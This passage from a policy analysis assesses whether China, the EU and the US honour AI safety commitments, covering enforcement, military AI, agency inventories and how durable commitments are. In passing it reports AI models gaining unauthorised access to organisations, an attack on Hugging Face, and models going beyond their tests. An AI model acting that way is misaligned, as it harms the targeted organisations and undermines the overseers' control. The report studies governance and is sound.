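Zhang's draft came before the campaigns of 2025 and 2026, which removed thousands of products. The campaigns complicate any claim of leniency but don't refute it, because a government can be strict about what chatbots say and still be relaxed about how capable they become. Most of the removed products were probably minor apps and websites, and taking them down does not slow the development of frontier models. Zhang also expected strictness about information, because she thinks fear of losing control over public debate is the main driver of Chinese AI regulation.

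Colville questions the government's motives, noting that the CAC's official commentary on an earlier safety framework said the framework would help "gain international trust" and prepare for Chinese AI to expand abroad. He also expects growth to take priority when it conflicts with safety. The government wants AI to reach 70% of society and the economy within two years, and provincial officials have often ignored safety rules to meet central targets, as they did with environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s. Freely downloadable models are hard to protect from misuse, but Xi has promised the world more cooperation on them, so Colville thinks the government cannot reverse course.

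The opposite argument is that China already binds its developers more than the United States does. An article in *Nature* in late 2025, which Colville disputes, described China as the world leader in AI governance and urged other countries to engage with it. The claim is strong on legal duties. A Chinese company generally cannot offer a chatbot to the public until officials have had a chance to test it, whereas an American company can refuse the Trump administration's review without breaking any law, though refusing might hurt it in other ways. Bit Wise adds that China could later use the same system to address frontier risks.

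China also does reasonably well on the test of whether a government enforces its rules against companies it favours. The filing requirement applies to national champions such as Alibaba and Baidu, and Mills reports that in 2026 the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jimeng AI and the video editor Jianying, for labelling failures. Tech Jack Solutions calls a set of actions announced on 28 April the first known formal enforcement of the labelling rules, and notes that the details come from Xinhua, a state news agency. ByteDance could fix its labels cheaply, so China gave up little by sanctioning it. Beijing showed more willingness to hurt its own companies in 2020, when it halted the share offering of Ant Group, then the world's largest financial technology company, and followed with a crackdown across the technology sector, though that crackdown was about finance and monopoly power rather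 than AI safety.

The Chinese government has shown that it can inspect models, delay them and punish large companies. This is good evidence of its capacity, and of its sincerity about controlling content. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because no known case shows the government delaying a national champion's model for that reason. The system still has potential uses beyond censorship. Government testers already have access to every public chatbot, so they could add questions about weapons or deception much faster than a state that would have to pass a law first.

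### The European Union's first months of enforcement

The European Union's record is much shorter, but its rules cover the right risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks they must address, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

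The office has four main powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out in order of severity:

| Power | What the office can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, model reports and summaries of training data | Requests to more than 30 providers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model with outside experts and demand access to it, including source code | None known |
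| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None known |
| Fines (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion. The Act applies the same 3% ceiling to companies that ignore a request for information, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives the same figure, but Christoph puts the maximum at 1%. The difference matters because requesting information is the only one of the four powers that the office is known to have used.

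Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of the most advanced models were also asked about their extra duties. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, some about safety and others about copyright. This was a fairly quick start. Christoph had warned in May that the office would look passive if it waited for an accident before asking anything.

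Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the EU AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents to be insufficient.

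These requests are the closest any of the three governments has come to enforcing a frontier safety rule over a loss of control. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, presumably because it regulates models on the European market and a model in a test environment may not be on any market. If it doesn't cover them, the Act has a gap like the one in China's filing rule, and may leave out some of the worst accidents.

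The Commission has spoken more firmly than it has acted. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Such a threat commits the Commission to little until it has to carry it out or drop it.

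Four months is too soon to read much into the absence of fines. When the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months but issued no fines in the early cases during the first year. It was still using that law in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into sexual images made with X's Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If the Commission has not carried out any evaluation or issued any order by late 2027, that would be much stronger evidence against the EU's commitment, especially if there have been more break-ins by then.

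The more immediate doubt is whether regulators have the capacity to enforce the Act. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. National authorities, which enforce much of the rest of the Act, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point. Postponing some of the Act's other rules did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

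It is hard to test whether the European Commission would act against companies it favours, because most frontier developers are American. A large fine on OpenAI would show that the Commission was willing to anger Washington, but not that it would restrain a European company. The French developer Mistral is the natural test case. It has signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and the Commission has promised to trust signatories more than other companies and make fewer requests of them. If Mistral had a serious incident, outsiders could compare how the Commission treated it with how it had treated OpenAI and Anthropic.

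### American enforcement under an older law

The United States has no federal law that sets safety requirements for frontier models. The nearest equivalent, a duty in Biden's executive order to report on powerful models, ended after Trump cancelled the order. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier developers, has been in force since January 2026 and allows penalties of up to $1 million. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill, not yet law, that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. It would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), so a four-day violation could cost as much as the Californian maximum.

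Federal officials have therefore turned to consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry in summer 2026. By mid-October it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

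The FTC can subpoena evidence that a voluntary review might miss. But the consumer law it enforces was not written for this problem and does not specify which tests a developer must run before a release. The FTC's clearest case would be against a company that told customers its models were safe while knowing they were not. A company that made no promises would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its models were more dangerous. The FTC could instead argue that weak safeguards are unfair, but it would have to show that they caused substantial harm to consumers. That is difficult if engineers stopped the model in time or if the victim was another company.

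Because of these limits, the inquiry is stronger evidence of the government's willingness to investigate than of a settled safety policy. It partly passes the test of favoured companies, because Trump wants American companies to win the AI race and OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the country's leading developers. The investigation is a real burden, since Anthropic says it could bring significant costs and changes to its models. But companies have legal reasons to warn investors of every possible problem, so the warning does not prove that the changes will happen.

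The choice of targets weakens the evidence. Anthropic had told investors that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The demand for testimony arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI had the best-known incidents, so an agency investigating incidents would naturally start with them. The FTC also said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify and that it would contact more organisations.

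An outsider can tell these explanations apart by watching which companies the FTC questions next. Google, Meta and xAI have all signed the White House accord, and at least Google and Meta have disclosed or faced reports of models that went beyond their tests. If the FTC asks them similar questions, the inquiry will look more like safety enforcement. If it pursues only a company that has fallen out with the administration, foreign governments will have little reason to treat the inquiry as evidence that the United States restrains its own developers.

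## What governments themselves buy, build and deploy

A government has fewer excuses for how it uses AI itself than for failing to restrain a company, which it can blame on weak laws, slow courts or the company's lawyers. Officials decide what to buy and which safeguards to attach, and they can usually cancel a system without asking a legislature for new powers. Restraint also affects the government directly, because a ministry that waits for test results has to do without the tool in the meantime. An insincere government would rather avoid this, so accepting it is a fairly good sign that a commitment is sincere.

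Military AI is a harder test of a government's safety commitments than civilian AI such as a tax office's chatbot, because an army may fear that delaying a weapon will lose it a war. Military AI is also often exempt from the rules that governments write for everyone else. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Outsiders therefore have to judge how a state treats its own most dangerous systems by its conduct.

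### Where to look

Governments leave several kinds of public record of the AI they use:

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What an agency wants a system to do, and which tests it must pass | Secret contracts are missing, and some notices lead to nothing |
| Budgets | Which programmes are growing | Categories change, and cheap software barely shows up |
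| Military doctrine | What commanders expect machines to do | Officers also write about weapons that nobody has built |
| Use inventories | Which tools agencies run, and with what safeguards | Agencies classify their own tools |
| Waivers | When officials found a safeguard too inconvenient | A total of zero could mean good compliance or poor reporting |
| Adoption targets | What officials' superiors will reward | A target may count trivial uses |

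Procurement notices can be the most revealing evidence, because a supplier needs precise instructions. Suppose Ruritania promises that a person will approve every strike, but its army then asks for drones that can find and hit moving targets after an enemy jams their radio link. Nobody can approve a strike over a jammed link, so either the army counts the decision to launch the drone as approval, which is a much weaker form of control, or it does not intend to keep the promise.

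### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest promise that the United States and China have made about military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). The Chinese version is almost identical but adds that humans should have this control "instead of AI" (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

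Both governments published the promise, so neither can easily deny having made it. But it is what Downs and colleagues call shallow, because it required little that they would not have done anyway. The Biden administration had already said in its 2022 nuclear review that it would keep a human in the loop, and few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

The promise also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse the satellite images, warn of an attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might have little choice but to trust it. Outsiders cannot check even the final decision, because launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

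The statement is still somewhat informative, even though it binds neither government, because each wants the other to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons and neither gains much by lying about its own. But the two governments have been slow to build on it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi have their officials work out how to implement and verify the promise, and invite other nuclear powers to join. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that China had raised AI when the two leaders met in South Korea in October 2025, but that no further discussions had followed. It proposed that experts from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations, perhaps starting with whether to allow AI to be the only source of a warning of incoming missiles.

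### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement, and does not mention military uses of AI.

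The claim that the two leaders reached a military agreement comes from Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the last could be met by a general ordering an offensive and leaving the rest to machines.

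The United States and China have both said publicly that humans should control AI, but only the United States has reported an agreement that covers military AI. China may have agreed to this in private, though Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. International inspectors seem unlikely for now, since Trump rejected global regulation of AI at about the same time (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

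The two governments could clear up much of the doubt by publishing one text. They have an early opportunity because they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and their leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the Pentagon's own rules allow

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz explained. A commander might meet its looser standard of human judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

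Bessent's first version of the Shenzhen agreement is therefore stricter than the American rule, while his last is looser. If the Pentagon amended the directive to require a person to approve each attack, that would be strong evidence that the administration meant the strict version. If it leaves the directive unchanged, the agreement has probably not changed American practice.

The Pentagon has mostly been trying to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 it launched an AI Acceleration Strategy. *Governance of AI*, an Atlantic Council brief (Felt and Pan, 2026), describes the strategy as a shift towards using advanced and agentic AI in military operations. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the department to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board to remove bureaucratic barriers. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater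 risk than "imperfect alignment". He may be right if a rival is about to overtake the United States, but his approach means knowingly accepting some of the risk that the Bletchley signatories resolved to address. The strategy did not repeal the directive, so outsiders can watch whether the department still carries out its weapons reviews in full or starts to waive them.

The United States also declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China declined too, although its delegate, Li Chijiang, used the meeting to promote "human-centered military artificial intelligence". CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Israel and Russia also refused. In a 2023 debate at the United Nations, a Russian diplomat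 said that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". His remark was more informative than any of these refusals because a government has little reason to say this unless it is true.

### China's doctrine and purchases

Chinese military planners expect "intelligentized" warfare to be the next stage after mechanised and networked warfare, with AI helping commanders decide faster and directing uncrewed weapons. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China sees AI as central to its military power, and Yuan (2026) reports that the army has set 2035 as an important milestone. Yuan also cites Chinese journal articles on how AI will change the balance between attack and defence and what generative AI could do in future wars.

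Procurement records are better evidence of what the Chinese military will use than articles, which show what officers are discussing. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 of the military's procurement records from 2020. It was buying autonomous vehicles and software for analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would need repair, which shows that it was acting on its doctrine. But the records are old, exclude secret contracts and rarely show whether a person has to approve an attack.

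China's official position on human control of weapons places few limits on its army. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China defined lethal autonomous weapons as having several features at once, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch would not meet this definition, so China could support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and still build nearly anything its commanders are likely to want.

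Nothing the American or Chinese government is known to have done clearly breaks its promises about human control of weapons, mainly because the promises are so loose. The American promises are easier to check because the Pentagon has published a rule that outsiders can compare with its behaviour. China has no known public equivalent, which makes a violation harder to detect but does not show that Chinese commanders exercise less control over their weapons.

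### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American company Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond the law, in line with the January strategy in which Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" in AI contracts. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence work. The Next Web describes the dispute in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

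The Pentagon's main argument is that decisions about military use of AI belong to the elected government and the officers who answer to it, not to Anthropic's executives, whom nobody elected. Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They considered extra contractual limits unnecessary and potentially harmful, for instance if a commander had to stop during an operation to ask whether a company's lawyers would object. A supplier that keeps some influence over its model might also alter or withhold it at a critical moment. This argument should appeal even to people who worry about AI, since the next company to demand a say in military operations might have worse values than Anthropic.

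Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current AI models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Officials can lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. If he is right, a promise to obey the law does not rule out mass surveillance. Anthropic was willing to support most other military work, and companies are normally free to refuse a sale they think is unsafe.

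The courts have so far reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld another 2–1, with the majority accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The rulings concern the government's power to designate the company and do not settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

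The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's two limits is not good evidence that it wants to do what they would forbid, because officials who believed in both limits might still have refused to let a supplier impose them. Soon after the talks with Anthropic broke down, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it reflected similar limits. This suggests that officials objected less to the limits than to a company having final authority over them.

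The designation is more worrying than the refusal, because the Pentagon could have protected its independence by switching to another supplier. Defenders of the designation can reply that switching would not remove the risk, since other contractors might build Claude into their own products. But the designation also shows other companies what could happen if they ask for limits. Foreign governments should assume that American promises of human control depend mainly on the Pentagon's own rules, which it can change, and on whether Congress and the courts are willing to intervene.

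### Safeguards in American civilian agencies

American civilian agencies are much easier to observe than the Defense Department. Most have to publish an inventory of how they use AI, but the Defense Department does not, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains. GAO's auditors had to work from a classified list of more than 200 military AI activities. According to Felt and Pan, civilian and other reporting agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026 and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on things such as people's rights or safety.

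Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on these uses or stop them. The safeguards include testing before deployment, monitoring for harm, trained staff, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. The earlier audits mostly checked whether agencies had filed plans. This deadline was a better test because missing it meant giving up a tool. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what agencies had published later that month:

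| Agency | What it did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development | Nothing reported |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, which removes personal details from documents | Nothing reported |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring procedures and an independent review |
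| State | Retired one use that had been in a pilot | Details of an appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact | The safeguards no longer applied |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services | Had not published an updated inventory | Any public evidence of compliance |

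The four tools at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence of restraint here, because the department stopped using tools it had already deployed. It is harder to judge the agencies that changed a label. The Energy Department's two uses included Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that plausibly does not decide anybody's rights. But an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards would also change the label. An outsider would need to know whether staff had changed how they used the tool or only how they described it.

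The missing inventories matter more because some belong to departments with great power over individuals. Department of Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identities against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse because officials had known about the deadline. They had a year's notice, and the Biden administration had introduced similar requirements a year before that.

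An agency can also keep a tool that lacks a particular safeguard if its chief AI officer grants a waiver. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 compliance plans in 2025. All but three described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. By April 2026, FedScoop had found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department did not class this tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver.

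An agency can report fewer waivers without becoming safer, because it can relabel a system so that it needs no waiver. A published waiver identifies the missing safeguard and the official who approved its removal, so a journalist or legislator can ask about it. A rise in waivers could therefore be good news if it meant that agencies had become more honest.

These inventories provide little evidence about loss of control, because the rules mainly address harm to people affected by government decisions. They do show whether agencies will limit tools they find useful. In 2026, some agencies limited such tools, but several did not explain how they reached their decisions.

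### China's AI+ targets

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, gave officials targets for spreading AI. Its "AI+" plan called for new AI terminals and agents to reach an adoption rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Terminals include devices such as phones and cars with AI built in. The plan covers science, industry, consumer products, public services and government itself.

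The plan also calls for better safety, including work on AI's opaque reasoning and its tendency to make things up. But it sets percentages and dates for adoption and no comparable target for safety. Officials whose superiors judge them by numerical targets will tend to neglect goals without them, which is why Colville worried that provinces would put growth first.

China's AI adoption targets are weak evidence about the most dangerous systems. If most people buy a phone with an AI assistant, the country could move much closer to 70% without anyone building a more capable model. Agents matter more because they can act on a user's behalf. If the State Council added a target for the share of agents that had passed an independent test, with the same deadlines as the adoption targets, it would show that officials could make room for safety among their priorities.

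### Why money is a weak measure

People sometimes compare a government's spending on AI safety with its spending on AI in general. For the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which was responsible for testing frontier models, while the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI, 180 times as much.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as AI. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, which is 1,340 times the institute's $10 million. But about $9.4 billion of the request was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, and an aircraft costs far more than a test of its software. The ratio grew more than sevenfold partly because the category changed.

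Prices can distort the comparison in the other direction. In 2025, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI offered their models to US federal agencies for a year at $1 or less, as FedScoop reported. An agency could therefore give AI to its entire staff with little change to its budget.

Even with accurate accounts, the right ratio of safety to capability spending is unclear. Testing a model usually costs much less than building one, and some safety work is done within programmes budgeted as capability. A large budget is also of little use to testers who cannot get access to the models. Comparing the funding of similar institutes works somewhat better. Britain's institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year, several times the American figure, although Britain has a much smaller economy. China's closest equivalent is a network of existing institutions with no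 known budget of its own, so it cannot be compared in this way.

Spending is most useful as a test of capacity. Outsiders would learn more from how many frontier models an institute tested before release, how long it had for each one and whether its findings ever delayed anything.

### Can a government move fast and still care about safety?

The main objection to judging governments by what they deploy is that a government can deploy AI quickly and still care about safety. The high-impact tools at Veterans Affairs include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. If it finds cancers that doctors miss, delaying it could lead to deaths. A government that fears AI-driven cyberattacks has a good reason to buy AI that can stop them. There may also be a good reason to buy some AI weapons, since a more accurate system could kill fewer civilians. Officials who use AI every day may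 also understand its failures better than officials who only read about them.

The objection is right about speed alone, so a large number of deployed systems is weak evidence about a government's sincerity. Its safeguards are better evidence, especially whether they keep up with those systems. The Pentagon's record on this is poor. In May 2025, eight months before the acceleration strategy, Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of weapons by about half. He said it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. That may be partly true, but a department that planned to adopt new models within 30 days had good reason to want more independent testers.

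A government's commitments are also more credible if it has given up a useful system because the system had not passed its tests. The four tools at Veterans Affairs may be a small example, although the department did not publicly explain each decision. Neither the United States nor China is known to have given up an autonomous weapon for this reason.

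## Whether a commitment survives a change of government or of interest

Audits and procurement records show what a government has done so far, but a promise about AI may have to last for years. During that time, the officials who made it may leave office or find that it no longer suits them.

### Why a sincere government may break its word

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can adopt the best available plan, intend to follow it, and still have good reason to drop it later, even if its aims stay the same and nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this time inconsistency.

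"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there could announce that it will never build flood defences. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost of a dam. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dam. This happens even though each of the government's decisions is the best one available at the time, so short-sightedness is not the cause. To keep people off the plain, the government needed a law against building there before any houses went up.

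Suppose Ruritania leads the world in AI and promises to test its next powerful system for six months before releasing it. The minister expects the tests to prevent 10 units of harm from accidents and the delay to lose 4 units of business. The promise is sincere, because the minister expects a net gain of 6 units from keeping it. When the system is ready a year later, a rival has pulled ahead. The tests would still prevent 10 units of harm, but a six-month delay might make the rival's lead permanent, and the minister now estimates the loss from delay at 15 units. Keeping the promise would mean a net loss of 5 units, so the same minister, with the same values, releases the system untested.

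Anyone who heard the promise could have predicted this. If there was a 40% chance that a rival would be ahead by then, even a completely sincere promise had only a 60% chance of being kept. Ruritania could have passed a law forcing itself to delay in either case. It would then lose 5 units 40% of the time, or 2 on average. The law is worth passing if being trusted gains Ruritania more than 2 units, perhaps because the rival agrees to test its own systems. If trust is worth less than that, a sensible government won't bind itself, and other countries should expect it to break its promise if the rival is ahead.

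Companies can make the problem worse, as the house builders did. If Ruritania's developers expect the minister to waive the delay, they will promise customers an early launch and do little to prepare for the tests, which makes the delay harder to enforce. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes a similar spiral between states. Insecure states refuse to bind themselves, their weak agreements reassure nobody, and so they stay insecure. Reddy expects visible harm to lead to stricter rules eventually, but expects them to come late and to be weakened by lobbying.

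### What makes a promise hard to undo

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for any person or body that has to agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that policies last longer when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. Two legislative chambers may therefore do little to protect a commitment if the same party controls both and its members agree.

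A US president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a federal statute normally requires both houses of Congress and the president. Passing a statute is just as hard, so the commitments most likely to last also take the longest to make.

Giving a decision to an independent agency takes it away from the people who will be tempted to change it. Many countries have done this with interest rates, because politicians may promise low inflation and then want a boom before an election. If ministers could not dismiss the head of an AI regulator, the regulator might block a release even when ministers were desperate to catch up with a rival. It would need the legal power to do so, because independence is of little use to an agency that can only give advice.

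A legislature can also weaken an agency without voting to abolish it, by withholding money from one that needs new funds every year. A budget for several years at least delays this. If a commitment is in a treaty, foreign governments will object to a reversal, but treaties are often easier to leave than to join. Under Trump, the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, each time on the president's decision alone.

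All these devices also make mistakes harder to correct, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. A legislature can reduce the problem by writing the duty to test into law and letting a regulator update the tests.

### Elections and one-party rule

Elections give opponents of a policy a regular chance to undo it. Since Xi Jinping became China's leader in 2012, the American presidency has changed parties three times. A change of leadership is less likely to end a Chinese commitment than an American one, and China has steadily expanded its filing rules for AI since 2022.

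However, very little stops a Chinese leader from changing policy. China's constitution limited presidents to two terms until 2018, when the national legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to two. The government defended its "zero-COVID" restrictions for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in late 2022, after protests and as the economy weakened. The filing rules have lasted because the leadership still wants their effects, and nobody outside the leadership could keep the rules in place if it no longer did.

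Foreign governments assessing an American promise should ask what the party out of power thinks of it and when the next election is. For a Chinese promise, they should ask whether it would still suit the leadership if China took the lead in AI or fell further behind. If a commitment has been written into law, a democracy can offer more protection against a change of government or of interest, because its courts and legislature can hold a leader to a law he dislikes.

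### The Biden order and what outlived it

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the repealing order as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months, though agencies had carried out much of it by then. Stanford HAI notes that the Trump administration also rescinded the main guidance to agencies on their own use of AI.

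A change of party doesn't always end a president's AI orders. Biden could have cancelled Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020, but both were still on GAO's list of current requirements in 2025. Presidents cancel a predecessor's order only if they object to it or see some advantage in cancelling it.

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up in the Commerce Department to test frontier models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit emphasised cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, threats from foreign AI systems, and resisting foreign regulation of American companies. Testing continued and probably widened. Under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Taft's *President Trump Signs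 Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models by June 2026.

The centre has since weakened, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now its acting director. It still gets only $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress began asking about in August. In the autumn it took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

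Officials are also moving the centre closer to the president. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior staff would work under two White House officials (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. The critics' worry seems better founded as long as the centre publishes nothing. Publishing an unfavourable report on a leading American model would be reassuring.

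Meanwhile, the administration's own interests had changed. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that such models alarmed federal officials and led the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures. PBS reported that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Trump objected to a delay while he thought his country was still ahead, whereas the government in the Ruritanian example gave up its delay after losing the lead.

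He signed a narrower order 12 days later. According to The Next Web, the draft had proposed a 90-day review of new models. The signed order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access for up to 30 days. It explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, which is stricter than anything in the voluntary scheme.

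By autumn, the White House was combining voluntary checks with promises not to slow the industry. The day he signed the accord with the six companies, Trump said he would "never stifle" AI and rejected calls for guardrails, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, though Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

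| Measure under Biden | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023 | Repealed |
| Duty to report on powerful models | Ended after the repeal |
| Safeguards on agencies' own use of AI | Original guidance rescinded, but similar safeguards apply to high-impact uses |
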